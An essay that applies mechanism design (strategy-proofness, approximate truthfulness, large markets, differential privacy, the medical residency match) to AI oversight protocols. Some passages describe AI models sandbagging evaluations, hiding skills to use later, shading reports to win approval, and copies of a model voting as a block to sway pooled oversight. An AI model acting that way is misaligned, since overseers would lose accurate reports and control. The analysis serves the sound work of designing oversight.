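# Approximate incentive compatibility as a design target for AI oversight protocols

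## What exact and approximate truthfulness mean, and why a designer might accept less than exact

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and may have reason to lie about it. These rules, called mechanisms, take reports from participants and return outcomes or rewards. Examples include auctions, elections, and the computer program that assigns medical graduates to hospitals in the United States. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when participants do best by reporting truthfully, and approximately incentive compatible when lying could gain them only a little. Some large markets use approximately incentive compatible mechanisms. Researchers have recently applied these terms to the oversight of AI systems, where the reports come from the systems themselves or from the people who rate them. Whether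 approximate truthfulness is good enough there depends on how much a liar can gain, who can find that gain, and what effect it has during training.

Every participant in a mechanism has a type, which is whatever it privately wants, knows or can do. In an auction, a bidder's type is what the item is worth to them. The participant sends a report, the mechanism turns all the reports into an outcome, and the participant's payoff is the value of that outcome to someone of its type. A misreport is any report that differs from what the participant privately wants or believes.

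A well-chosen rule can lead selfish participants to a result that none of them was aiming for. In the textbook case, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece first, so a greedy cutter cuts evenly. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal to bring incentive compatibility into AI alignment, uses this example with AI systems in place of the two people. A system's type is either the parameters of its neural network or the objective it acquired in training.

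### An oversight protocol as a mechanism

An AI oversight protocol is a mechanism in which AI systems or their raters submit reports, and someone uses the result to train, rank, deploy or restrict a model. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops this description in detail. In its model, an AI's type consists of the actions it can carry out, its preferences over results, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before it acts. Reports include scores on pre-deployment evaluations, proposed actions awaiting approval, interviews about the system's own capabilities, track records from probationary periods, and behaviour during training. The reward depends on the report and on what the system does afterwards. It can vary by degree, as when post-training reinforces some behaviour a little more than other behaviour,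 or it can be all or nothing, with a reward of minus infinity representing a prohibition.

A developer might test a model for hacking skill and restrict any model that scores high. The model is the participant, its real skill is part of its type, and its score is its report. Failing on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, is a misreport. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a model can lie about its capability only by understating it, since it cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability. Because the AI acts after it reports, they define incentive compatibility as honesty plus obedience. A mechanism that meets their definition must also deter a double deviation, in which a model hides a skill at the evaluation and then uses it.

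What an AI "wants" is contested, but Bergemann and colleagues allow preferences to be shorthand for coherent choices. They describe two routes to a misreport. A model may understand that it is being evaluated and that its score will affect how people treat it later. Repeated selection may also lead to misreports without any such understanding, because developers retrain or remove the policies they catch misbehaving, while policies that misbehave only where oversight is weak survive. In both cases, the test for truthfulness is whether a different report would have earned more.

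*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a protocol in which the designer scores an AI's report against what later happens, and the same report also determines whether the AI gets approval to act on its own. The score alone may favour accuracy, but an AI that values approval has a reason to shade its report toward the approval threshold. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the designer is a regulator, and the participants with private types are the firms that provide the models.

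### Deferred acceptance, and a hospital that gains by lying

A mechanism is strategy-proof if truth is a best report for every participant, whatever the others report. Write u(t; r, s) for the expected payoff of a participant of type t who reports r while the others report s. Strategy-proofness is then the condition

u(t; t, s) ≥ u(t; r, s) for every t, every r and every s.

Deferred acceptance, a mechanism David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, best shows how a rule can meet this condition for some participants and fail it for others. In the version where applicants propose, each applicant first applies to their top-choice hospital. Each hospital tentatively holds the best acceptable application and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to the next hospital on their lists, and a hospital that receives a better application drops the one it was holding. When no rejected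 applicant has anywhere left to apply, the held applications become final.

The result is a stable matching, one in which no two parties would both rather be matched to each other than keep their current matches. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) gives the short proof. If an applicant prefers another hospital to the one they ended up with, they must already have applied there, and that hospital rejected them for someone it preferred, so it would not want to switch.

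Now suppose there are two applicants and two hospitals with one post each. Applicant 1 prefers hospital X to hospital Y, and applicant 2 prefers Y to X. But X prefers applicant 2, and Y prefers applicant 1. If everyone is truthful, applicant 1 applies to X and applicant 2 applies to Y. Each hospital receives only one application, so the procedure stops after one round. Both applicants get their first choice, and both hospitals get their second.

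Hospital X can do better by declaring applicant 1 unacceptable. It then rejects applicant 1, who applies to Y. Hospital Y was holding applicant 2 but prefers applicant 1, so it drops applicant 2, who applies to X and is the applicant X wanted. Hospital Y also gains, without changing its own report, and both applicants end up with their second choice.

The applicants have no such opportunity. Roth recounts that Dubins and Freedman, and Roth himself, proved in the early 1980s that no one on the proposing side can do better than to report truthfully. An applicant who tries for a favourite hospital and fails loses nothing, because the next hospital on the list has not yet committed to anyone.

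### Three ways to allow a small gain

Strategy-proofness is very demanding because it fails if a single participant could gain even slightly by lying in just one configuration of everyone's preferences. The usual relaxations all allow a gain of up to ε from lying, and they differ in what the liar is assumed to know.

Hospital X makes the differences concrete. Let its first choice be worth 1 to it, its second choice 0.6, and an empty post 0.

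The strictest relaxation is the ex post one, so called because it judges the lie after all the other reports are in:

u(t; r, s) − u(t; t, s) ≤ ε for every t, every r and every s.

This bound holds even for a participant who knows what everyone else will report. X moves from 0.6 to 1 in the example, so ε must be at least 0.4. A large population does not necessarily allow a smaller ε. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) describes an auction, of the kind governments use to sell bonds, in which every winner pays the same market-clearing price. There are two units for sale per bidder, and all bidders but one ask for two units at $100 each. If the remaining bidder also asks for two, demand equals supply and the price is $100. If she asks for one instead, supply exceeds demand by one unit and the price falls to zero, whether there are ten bidders or ten thousand.

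To profit, though, she has to know everybody's bid. The interim relaxation takes that knowledge away. The participant knows its own type and has only a belief b about what the others will report, and the bound applies to the average gain under that belief:

E[u(t; r, s) − u(t; t, s)] ≤ ε for every t and every r, with s drawn from b.

Suppose hospital X is sure of the applicants' lists but thinks there is only a probability q that hospital Y prefers applicant 1. If Y in fact prefers applicant 2, then when X lies, Y turns applicant 1 away, applicant 2 stays at Y, and X ends up with an empty post. Lying therefore gives X an expected payoff of q, while telling the truth guarantees 0.6. X gains 0.1 by lying if q = 0.7 and loses 0.1 if q = 0.5, so whether lying pays off under the same mechanism depends on how much X knows about Y's preferences.

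The strength of the guarantee depends on which beliefs the bound has to cover. A designer who uses the common Bayes-Nash version checks only one belief, the true distribution of types, and assumes that everybody knows it. Azevedo and Budish's criterion, strategy-proofness in the large, covers every belief under which the others' reports are independent draws and every type has positive probability. It requires only that the gain from misreporting vanish as the population grows.

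An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single participant can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In symbols, if σ(t) is the report that a participant's strategy prescribes for type t, the condition is

E[u(t; r, s) − u(t; σ(t), s)] ≤ ε for every t and every r, with s the reports that the others' strategies produce.

Here the participant has to anticipate the others' strategies as well as their likely types. The definition also uses σ(t) in place of the truthful report, so an equilibrium can include lies. Suppose everyone knows everyone's preferences, and X falsely declares applicant 1 unacceptable while the other three are truthful. Both hospitals get their first choice, and neither applicant can improve on the result by reporting anything else, so this is an equilibrium with ε equal to zero. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) notes that every set of strategies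 is an ε-equilibrium for some ε, so calling something an ε-equilibrium is uninformative unless ε is given. An ε-equilibrium is a standard of truthfulness only when its strategies are the truthful ones, which is how *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) defines its ε-Bayes-Nash truthful mechanisms.

The bound ε on the gain from misreporting has meaning only relative to a range of payoffs. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) confines payoffs to the range from 0 to 1, so ε is a share of the most that anyone could gain from misreporting under any mechanism, and an ε of 1 rules out nothing. If payoffs had no fixed range, multiplying them by a thousand would multiply the gain by a thousand, and only an exactly strategy-proof mechanism could keep every such gain below a fixed ε. The same problem arises in AI training, where the designer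 can rescale rewards, so a claim that a model can gain at most 0.01 by misreporting means little unless the best and worst possible rewards are also given.

### Why exactness is costly

Designers accept ε-truthfulness because exact truthfulness can require giving up other things they want. Zhang and colleagues call incentive compatibility a "free lunch" because of the revelation principle, which holds that whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a direct mechanism, which simply asks participants for their types, can also achieve with truthful reports. That description fits only Bayes-Nash truthfulness, and in the principle's traditional form the designer has to know what the participants believe about one another to build the direct mechanism. Strategy-proofness doesn't depend on those beliefs, but a series of impossibility theorems shows what a designer must give up to get it.

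One of the earliest impossibility results is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. In its usual form, it states that a voting rule with no element of chance and three or more possible winners either makes one voter a dictator or gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to misreport. For example, a supporter of a hopeless candidate may vote for the lesser evil instead. Adding chance helps little, since every strategy-proof voting rule that uses chance is a random mixture of rules in which either only one voter has any influence or only two outcomes are possible. The theorem applies to a panel of raters who vote on which of three models to release.

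In matching, exact truthfulness conflicts with stability. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no mechanism that always yields a stable matching makes truthful reporting a best choice for everyone. The two-hospital example proves this. With truthful reports there are exactly two stable matchings, one that the applicants prefer and one that the hospitals prefer, and a stable mechanism has to choose one of them. If it chooses the applicants' favourite, hospital X can strike applicant 1 off its list, which leaves the hospitals' favourite as the only stable matching, so the mechanism must choose that instead. If it chooses the hospitals' favourite, applicant 1 can likewise force the applicants' favourite by refusing Y.

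A designer can confine the incentive to misreport to the hospitals, as applicant-proposing deferred acceptance does. When hospitals have several posts each, no stable mechanism makes truthful reporting optimal for every hospital. A designer willing to give up stability can let the participants on one side pick their partners in turn. This is efficient and strategy-proof, but it may leave a hospital and an applicant who would both rather be matched with each other.

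The third theorem deals with people who each receive several items, such as students choosing a timetable of courses. Pápai (2001), in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, proved that the only strategy-proof, efficient and non-bossy rules are sequential dictatorships, in which one person takes everything they want, another takes what they want from the remainder, and so on. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what another person receives without changing what they receive themselves. Azevedo and Budish omit this condition when they summarise the theorem as saying that only dictatorships are both strategy-proof and efficient. Ehlers and Klaus (2003), in *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems*, reached the same conclusion as Pápai by requiring instead that no group can gain by lying together.

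Dropping the efficiency requirement does not do much to avoid this harsh result. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) replaces efficiency with neutrality, which requires only that the names of the goods make no difference. This still leaves only rules with a fixed picking order and a fixed quota for each person. Suppose such a rule has to divide 1,000 goods among five people, and the last in line cares about only five of the goods. If each of the others may take more than one, they may take all five. The only quotas that always leave her something give the first four people one good each and her the other 996, which is absurd when everyone values all the goods equally. Fixed quotas can also waste value. Suppose one person values three goods at 11, 10 and 10, and another values them at 10, 1 and 1. If the first picks one good and the second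 takes the other two, they get 11 and 2, but if they swapped, they would get 20 and 10.

A serious objection to applying these results to AI is that all three theorems concern settings without money, and payments can make some of what they rule out possible. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, for instance, charges each bidder for the effect of its bid on everyone else and is both strategy-proof and efficient, although Azevedo and Budish list it among the mechanisms with important practical drawbacks. For an AI system, the payment is a reward signal, which need not cost the designer anything. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer can implement any outcome by scoring what each AI agent reports about the others, provided that rewards are free and unbounded and the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another.

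They offer this as a benchmark, and it depends on the fine detail of the agents' beliefs, a dependence that strategy-proofness was meant to remove. The designer is often constrained in other ways too. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, the designer has only a scoring rule and an approval decision, and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves guarantee does not apply. So the impossibility theorems probably apply most strongly where the reward is a fixed good such as deployment or autonomy, or where the participants are people.

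### What a small gain leaves intact

Market designers insisted on strategy-proofness for practical reasons, and Azevedo and Budish collect four. It is robust, because participants' best reports do not depend on what they believe about the others. It is simple, because nobody has to study the competition. It is fair, because participants who can't strategize are not disadvantaged. It also produces usable data, because the reports reveal what people want. An approximately truthful mechanism should be judged by which of these advantages remain when ε is small but not zero.

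Simplicity and fairness are the benefits of exact truthfulness most likely to survive when the requirement is relaxed. If working out the best lie takes time and effort that a participant values at c, and the lie gains at most ε, then telling the truth is sensible whenever ε is smaller than c. A naive participant who tells the truth anyway gives up at most ε. Whether robustness survives depends on how the requirement is relaxed. An ex post bound preserves nearly all of it, while a bound computed for one belief guarantees nothing to a participant who believes something else.

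The data are more at risk than the other three, because ε measures only the liar's gain. If hospital X valued its second choice at 0.99 instead of 0.6, its gain from lying would shrink to 0.01, but the lie would still send both applicants to their second choice and put a false statement in the record. A small ε can also mean that reports hardly matter to the people who make them. In a large election, one ballot almost never decides the result, so a voter gains next to nothing from either lying or being truthful.

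All of this assumes that participants ignore small gains. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* observes that many results in the field simply make this assumption. The assumption is plausible for a student or a hospital administrator, for whom c is real because someone has to find out what the others want and work through the consequences. It is much less plausible for an AI system in training. On the selection route that Bergemann and colleagues describe, no one weighs ε against c, and a policy that happens to misreport profitably may survive because it earned slightly more.

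## How the gain from misreporting can shrink as the population grows

A designer who cannot remove the gain from misreporting may be able to make it small by adding participants. In a majority vote between two options, a voter is pivotal, meaning that their report changes the result, only when the other voters are evenly split. If n other voters each choose by tossing a fair coin, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8% when n is 100 and 0.8% when n is 10,000. A pivotal voter may gain a lot from choosing the best report, but with 10,000 other voters this happens so rarely that the average gain is small. Halving the average gain takes four times as many voters.

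The strategy-proofness in the large of Azevedo and Budish extends this reasoning from votes to auctions, matching and other mechanisms.

### The criterion in full

The criterion applies to anonymous mechanisms, in which a participant's outcome depends on its own report and on how many others sent each possible report, but not on who sent them. Azevedo and Budish assume finitely many types and payoffs between 0 and 1. They define an interim allocation function, φₙ(r, m), as the lottery over outcomes that a participant faces when it reports r and the other n − 1 reports are drawn independently from a distribution m. In an auction, for example, φₙ(r, m) gives the probability of each combination of quantity and price for a bidder who bids r.

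Write uₜ[φ] for the expected payoff of a participant of type t from a lottery φ. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every distribution m that gives every type some chance and for every ε > 0, there is a population size n₀ such that

uₜ[φₙ(t, m)] ≥ uₜ[φₙ(r, m)] − ε for every n ≥ n₀, every type t and every misreport r.

A mechanism that fails this test is manipulable in the large.

The size n₀ may depend on m, so a population that is large enough under one distribution of reports may be too small under another. An ex post version would be much harder to satisfy, because a single n₀ would have to work for every possible list of reports. Of the mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish classify as strategy-proof in the large, only one meets the ex post version. Some designers still aim for the stricter standard. For example, *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026)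 bounds the gain from misreporting in a mechanism that assigns bundles of goods, and the bound holds at every combination of types.

Azevedo and Budish show that the bound on the gain still holds when participants are unsure about the distribution itself, as they usually are. For instance, raters might all be stricter than usual this month without anyone knowing it. If a participant thinks that one of several full-support distributions is the true one, each has its own n₀, and a population larger than the largest n₀ keeps the gain below ε in every case. The argument still requires reports to be independent once the distribution is fixed, so it does not cover participants who always send the same report as one another.

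*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) criticises all such criteria because they limit each participant's gain separately and then assume that each will settle for a nearly optimal report. It proposes a stronger property, uniform strategy-proofness, which requires that in a large market, with high probability, truthful reporting is exactly optimal for all participants at once. This would suit AI training better because it would usually leave no gain from misreporting, however small, for training to reinforce.

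### Why the absence of envy limits the gain

Checking directly whether a mechanism is strategy-proof in the large is laborious, but Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 shows that every envy-free mechanism has this property. A mechanism is envy-free if no participant ever prefers what another participant receives to what it receives itself.

The proof, which Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, give in full, splits the gain from a lie into two parts. Let c be the tally of reports, meaning the share of the population that sends each one. Let Φ(r | c) be what the mechanism gives to someone who reports r when the tally is c, and let P(c | r) be the probability of that tally when the participant reports r. The gain to a participant of type t from reporting r is then

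Σ P(c | t) · (uₜ[Φ(r | c)] − uₜ[Φ(t | c)]) + Σ (P(c | r) − P(c | t)) · uₜ[Φ(r | c)],

where both sums run over all possible tallies.

The first sum is the gain from taking the bundle of someone who reported r, with the tally held fixed. That is exactly how much type t envies type r, so in an envy-free mechanism it cannot be positive, apart from the rare case in which nobody else reports r. The second sum is the gain from shifting the tally. It is small because one report hardly changes the probability of any likely tally. Azevedo and Budish calculate that P(c | r) divided by P(c | t) equals

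[c(r)/m(r)] ÷ [c(t)/m(t)],

where c(r) is the share that reports r in the tally and m(r) is the expected share. If both reports turn up about as often as expected, the ratio is close to 1. In a large population they nearly always do, since shares rarely stray from their expected values by much more than 1/√n. The gain is therefore at most a constant times n^(−1/2+δ), where δ can be any positive number, however small. This is almost the same rate as for the pivotal voter.

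Many useful mechanisms break ties by lottery, and participants with bad lottery numbers may envy those with good ones. Theorem 1 also covers these mechanisms if they are envy-free but for tie-breaking, which means that after the lottery nobody envies a participant with a worse number. In a large population, people who report t and people who report r get about the same spread of lottery numbers, so there is little envy before the draw. The bound is weaker for these mechanisms, at about n^(−1/4+δ). Dividing the bound by ten takes roughly 100 times as many participants in an envy-free mechanism and 10,000 times as many in one that is envy-free but for tie-breaking. Actual gains can be much smaller than the bound. For example, if people pick items in a random order, nobody can gain by lying.

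The theorem can also explain why hospital X's lie in the earlier example would be worth less in a bigger market. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”*, extend it to mechanisms with several groups of participants, such as applicants and different kinds of hospital, provided that nobody can lie about which group they belong to. In a stable matching with ties broken by lottery, no hospital can envy a hospital of the same kind with a worse lottery number. If one did, that hospital and the applicant it wanted would both prefer to be matched to each other, which stability rules out. Deferred acceptance is therefore strategy-proof in the large for the hospitals too, as long as the number of kinds stays fixed while the market grows.

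These rates do not tell a designer how many participants are enough, because they are multiplied by a constant that depends on m and may be large, especially with very many types, as in course allocation. Azevedo and Budish concede that theory rarely shows whether 1,000 participants is a large population. The exception they give is a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit prices. If values are spread evenly over a range, six buyers and sellers are enough to come within one percent of full efficiency.

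Theorem 1 also implies that every anonymous voting rule is strategy-proof in the large, even one that elects the least popular candidate, because everyone in an election gets the same outcome and so nobody can envy anybody. Azevedo and Budish therefore define a strict version, which also requires that for each type, under some distribution of the others' reports, some misreport does worse than the truth by an amount that does not vanish as the population grows. The auctions and matching mechanisms they approve of meet this requirement, because a bid or a ranking still determines what the participant itself receives, but votes do not. A large panel of raters whose pooled scores decide whether a developer releases a model is a vote in this sense, so its size removes any selfish reason to rate carefully as well as the reason to lie.

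### What the liar has to know

In the uniform-price auction described earlier, a bidder who knows every other bid can drive the price to zero by asking for one unit instead of two. The auction is still strategy-proof in the large, because that criterion assumes she does not know the other bids. When the bids are independent draws from a full-support distribution, average demand usually exceeds supply at one price and falls short of it at the next price up. In a large auction, the lower of these two prices is almost certain to be the actual price, whether or not she asks for the extra unit. Occasionally average demand exactly equals supply. The price then settles at one of two neighbouring levels with equal probability, and her chance of tipping it from one to the other goes to zero as the auction grows, like a voter's chance of breaking a tie in a growing electorate.

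Uncertainty about other bids protects the auction from misreporting only if it affects the price. Suppose a bidder thinks that each of the others will bid for two units at either $100 or $200, with equal probability. She knows that they will all bid at least $100, so she can still almost certainly bring the price down to zero by asking for one unit. If she thinks instead that each of the others wants four units at either $100 or $25, the price is equally likely to be $100 or $25, and she can hardly influence which. Neither belief has full support, but only the first lets her profit from misreporting.

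An AI system may know more about the other participants than a bond dealer does. If the other reports come from copies of itself, it can predict them by considering what it would report. It is then in nearly the same position as the bidder who knows every bid, and the guarantee for independent draws no longer applies.

A pay-as-bid auction allocates units in the same way but charges each winner their own bid. Suppose each unit is worth $100 to a bidder and the clearing price is $60. If she bids $61 instead of her true value of $100, she wins the same units and saves $39 on each, without needing to influence the clearing price. The gain comes from the envy part of the formula, since a truthful bidder would rather have the deal of someone who bid $61, and adding participants does not reduce it. A larger auction may even make underbidding easier, because the clearing price is more predictable.

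### The classification and the field evidence

*Strategyproofness for “Price Takers” as a Desideratum for Market Design*, an early draft by Azevedo and Budish (2011), illustrates the difference with two restaurants. At an ordinary restaurant, ordering chicken could in theory raise the world price of chicken, but no diner would order fish for that reason. At the other, a customer who asks for chicken after it has run out cannot have fish either, because fish was not their first choice. Diners there have good reason to misstate what they want, no matter how many of them there are.

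The published paper sorts well-known mechanisms by the same distinction.

| Problem | Strategy-proof in the large | Manipulable in the large |
|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical units | Uniform-price auction | Pay-as-bid auction |
| Assigning one item to each person, such as a school place | Probabilistic serial mechanism; Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudo-market | Boston mechanism; adaptive Boston mechanism |
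| Assigning several items to each person, such as courses | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes; generalised Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudo-market | Bidding points auction; Harvard Business School draft |
| Two-sided matching | Deferred acceptance | Priority matching |
| Trade between buyers and sellers | Walrasian mechanism; double auction | — |

Pseudo-markets and the equal-incomes mechanism give everyone the same or nearly the same budget of artificial money and search for prices at which supply meets demand. The probabilistic serial mechanism, the only one to pass the ex post test, lets everyone accumulate shares of their favourite available item at the same speed, then uses those shares as probabilities in a lottery. The Boston mechanism resembles the strange restaurant because each school's places go first to the students who ranked it first.

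Whether a mechanism uses prices does not determine which column it belongs in. In the bidding points auction, students divide a budget of points among courses, and the highest bids win. Suppose a student has 90 points and values three courses equally, and winning a place in any of them takes a bid of at least 60. Bidding truthfully, 30 points on each, wins nothing, while bidding all 90 on one course wins that course, however many students are bidding.

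Azevedo and Budish claim that every mechanism known to have been seriously harmed by misreporting in large markets belongs in the right-hand column. For example, studies of pay-as-bid auctions of government debt found considerable shading, while studies of uniform-price auctions found almost none, even with as few as 13 bidders. Participation broadened when the US Treasury adopted the uniform-price format in the 1990s. The format is also associated with less corruption across countries, but that may reflect which countries choose it more than the format itself.

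This record supports the criterion less than it may appear to, because the failures were already known when the criterion was proposed, and it has not yet predicted any new ones. Milton Friedman criticised pay-as-bid auctions in 1960, Alvin Roth had criticised priority matching by 1990, and criticism of the Boston mechanism dates from 2003. The 2011 draft already used the pay-as-bid auction, the Boston mechanism and the bidding points auction as examples of what its new criterion would rule out. Azevedo and Budish also observe that the classification would not match the evidence if they judged gains ex post, since deferred acceptance and the uniform-price auction would then fail too.

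The paper also has few cases. Its field evidence covers five mechanisms in the right-hand column, and in the other column it comes mainly from uniform-price auctions and deferred acceptance. At least one comparison has another explanation, since Roth attributes the failure of priority matching to unstable matches. Deferred acceptance differs from priority matching in both stability and incentives, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

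An advantage of the criterion is that designers can classify a mechanism by proof, before anyone has used it. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) applies the criterion to its own proposal, a market in which workers acquire tasks with artificial money. As the number of workers grows, no single worker can move the prices. But the mechanism also adjusts each worker's budget to keep the allocation balanced, and the budgets depend on the reports. With two kinds of task, the preferred kind goes to the workers who report the strongest relative preference for it, so a worker with a mild preference gains by exaggerating, however many workers there are. The evidence that people exploit gains that persist in large markets is fairly good, but there is less evidence that they leave shrinking gains alone.

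### When copies report together

These guarantees all concern one participant who lies alone. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 voters are copies of one AI model and always vote the same way, while the other 9,800 toss fair coins. The margin between the two sides among the coin-tossers has a standard deviation of √9,800, or about 99 votes. The copies decide the result whenever that margin is below 200, or about two standard deviations, which happens about 96% of the time. With 100 copies, the figure would be about 68%. A single voter is pivotal 0.8% of the time if all the others toss coins.

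Adding voters does not help if the model's share of the votes stays the same. In a population of a million, 2% is 20,000 votes against a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the block practically always wins. The copies can vote as a block without communicating, because the same model often gives the same answer to the same question.

*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) shows that for almost all common voting rules, the critical size of a coalition is √n, where n is the number of voters. The result assumes that votes are independent draws, that every ranking of the candidates has some chance, and that every candidate has a real chance of winning. A coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner, while one much larger can almost always elect whomever it likes. Between the two, its power rises smoothly. The block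 of 200 is twice the square root of 10,000. In simulations of the single transferable vote, a system that eliminates candidates one at a time, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

These figures hold only when the contest is close. If the other 9,800 voters lean 60 to 40 against the block, they outvote it by more than a thousand and it has no influence. If they lean 51 to 49 against it, the block wins about half the time. An oversight protocol that pools AI reports is therefore most exposed to copies when the evidence is nearly balanced, which is when the overseer most needs the reports.

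### A bound that holds whatever the others do

Another way to limit the gain is to design the mechanism so that no single report can change the outcome much, even when the other reports are exactly tied. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) does this with differential privacy, a tool from privacy research that limits what anyone can learn about a single person from the result of a randomised procedure. A mechanism is α-differentially private if changing one participant's report never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^α, so a smaller α limits each report's influence more tightly.

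Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If no probability grows by more than a factor of e^α, an expected payoff can't either, so the most anyone can gain by lying is e^α − 1, which is less than 2α when α is below 1. With α = 0.01, someone can gain at most about 0.01 by lying. The bound holds whatever the others report, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about independence or what the liar knows. It also holds whatever the participants want, which is useful when a developer does not know an AI system's preferences.

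For a block of k participants who lie together, the factor becomes e^(kα), so the designer can calculate in advance how much the guarantee weakens as k grows. With α = 0.001, a single liar can gain at most about 0.001, and a block of 200 can gain at most e^0.2 − 1, or about 0.22.

McSherry and Talwar built such mechanisms with a general method, the exponential mechanism. It scores each outcome based on the reports, then picks an outcome at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. In a vote between A and B, it can weight each option by e^(αv/2), where v is its number of votes. If A leads by 5,100 to 4,900, A wins more than 99.99% of the time with α = 0.1, 73% with α = 0.01, and only 52.5% with α = 0.001.

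If 200 of A's voters switch to B together, the totals reverse. A's chance then falls from 73% to 27% with α = 0.01, but only from 52.5% to 47.5% with α = 0.001. Under the rule that resists the block, an honest lead of 200 votes also has almost no effect, because the rule cannot distinguish between the two. A designer who expects many copies of one model must either accept a less accurate result or find out which reports come from copies and count them as one.

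Even without copies, there is another problem. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) point out in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that privacy makes every report nearly optimal, so truth has no particular advantage over lies. A lie may even be the best report for everyone. In a version of their example, a seller uses the exponential mechanism, with revenue as the score, to choose between a price of 0.5 and a price of 1 for software that is worth either 0.75 or 1.25 to each buyer. Each report of 0.75 makes the low price slightly more likely, so every buyer does best to report 0.75 whatever the others do, though each gains very little by it. If the software is worth 1.25 to all of them and they all report 0.75, the seller will almost certainly charge 0.5 and earn half of what was available.

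### From nearly truthful to exactly truthful

Nissim and colleagues fix this by using, with a small probability q, a different rule that penalizes lying. Under this rule, the mechanism ignores the reports when it chooses the outcome, then makes each participant take the action that would be best for the type it reported. In the software example, the rule could always set the price at 1 and sell to exactly the buyers who reported a value of 1.25. A buyer whose value is 1.25 but who reported 0.75 cannot buy and misses a gain of 0.25. A buyer whose value is 0.75 but who reported 1.25 has to buy and loses 0.25.

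An agent who lies gains less than 2α under the private mechanism and loses 0.25 under the punishing rule. If the designer uses the punishing rule with probability q, telling the truth is therefore exactly optimal when 0.25q is at least 2α. With α = 0.01, using the punishing rule 8% of the time is enough. In general, q times the expected loss from a lie under the punishing rule must be at least 2α. As the population grows, the designer can lower α and q together, and the loss in the quality of the outcome shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n). The same method can turn an approximate guarantee into an exact one for any mechanism in which telling the truth is within ε of the best report, whatever the others do.

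Both ingredients are necessary. Suppose the software is worth either 1/n or 1.25 to each of n buyers, and the seller usually charges 1 if even one buyer reports the high value. If everyone reports 1/n, the price is close to zero. A high-value buyer who alone tells the truth raises the price to 1 and loses most of the benefit, and a rare punishment for lying cannot make up for that loss. A small punishment can outweigh the gain from lying only if the privacy part has already made that gain small. If the designer can charge money, payments can instead make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful, as Aaron Roth describes in *Privacy as a Desideratum* (2014).

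Nissim and colleagues list several limits on their method. One participant must not be able to change the designer's objective much, which excludes revenue from a single-item auction. The number of possible outcomes must not grow too fast, which makes matching difficult because every list of pairs is a separate outcome. And any two types must act differently in at least one outcome, or the punishing rule cannot make a liar worse off.

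That last condition would be the hardest to guarantee for an AI system. An overseer could occasionally hold a model to its own report, for example by barring it from tasks it claimed it could not do. This would set back a model that hid a skill in order to use it later. But if a model did not care about those tasks, it would lose nothing, and no value of q would make truthful reporting its best option.

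## The medical residency match: a relaxation that held up

The US National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns new doctors to residencies, which are hospital training posts. It uses a version of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, so hospitals can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and in rare cases applicants can too. Researchers have rerun past matches with altered preference lists, so they know unusually well how many participants could have gained.

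The NRMP replaced a chaotic market in which hospitals and students made deals earlier and earlier. Its first algorithm dates from 1951, and in the 1990s it still used a much-modified version in which residency programmes did most of the proposing. That favoured the programmes and gave some students a reason to misreport their preferences. A crisis of confidence followed, and Alvin Roth began studying alternatives in 1995. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the resulting applicant-proposing algorithm. Student organisations lobbied hard for the change, the NRMP's board adopted it unanimously, and the match first used the new algorithm in 1998.

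### Hospitals with several posts, and couples

Most residency programmes have several posts, which gives them more ways to gain than hospital X had in the earlier example. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give a case with five applicants. Programme A has three posts and ranks the applicants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Programme B has one post and ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Applicant 1 prefers B, and the other four prefer A. If everyone is truthful, A gets applicants 2, 3 and 4, and B gets applicant 1. If A instead strikes applicant 3 off its list, applicant 3 goes to B, which drops applicant 1, who then applies to A. A ends up with applicants 1, 2 and 4, exchanging its third choice for its first.

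A programme can also gain by declaring fewer posts than it has. But Kojima and Pathak prove that, under any stable mechanism, a programme can do at least as well by leaving some acceptable applicants off its list as by telling any other lie. This makes the programmes' incentives much easier to study, because researchers only need to consider which applicants a programme might omit.

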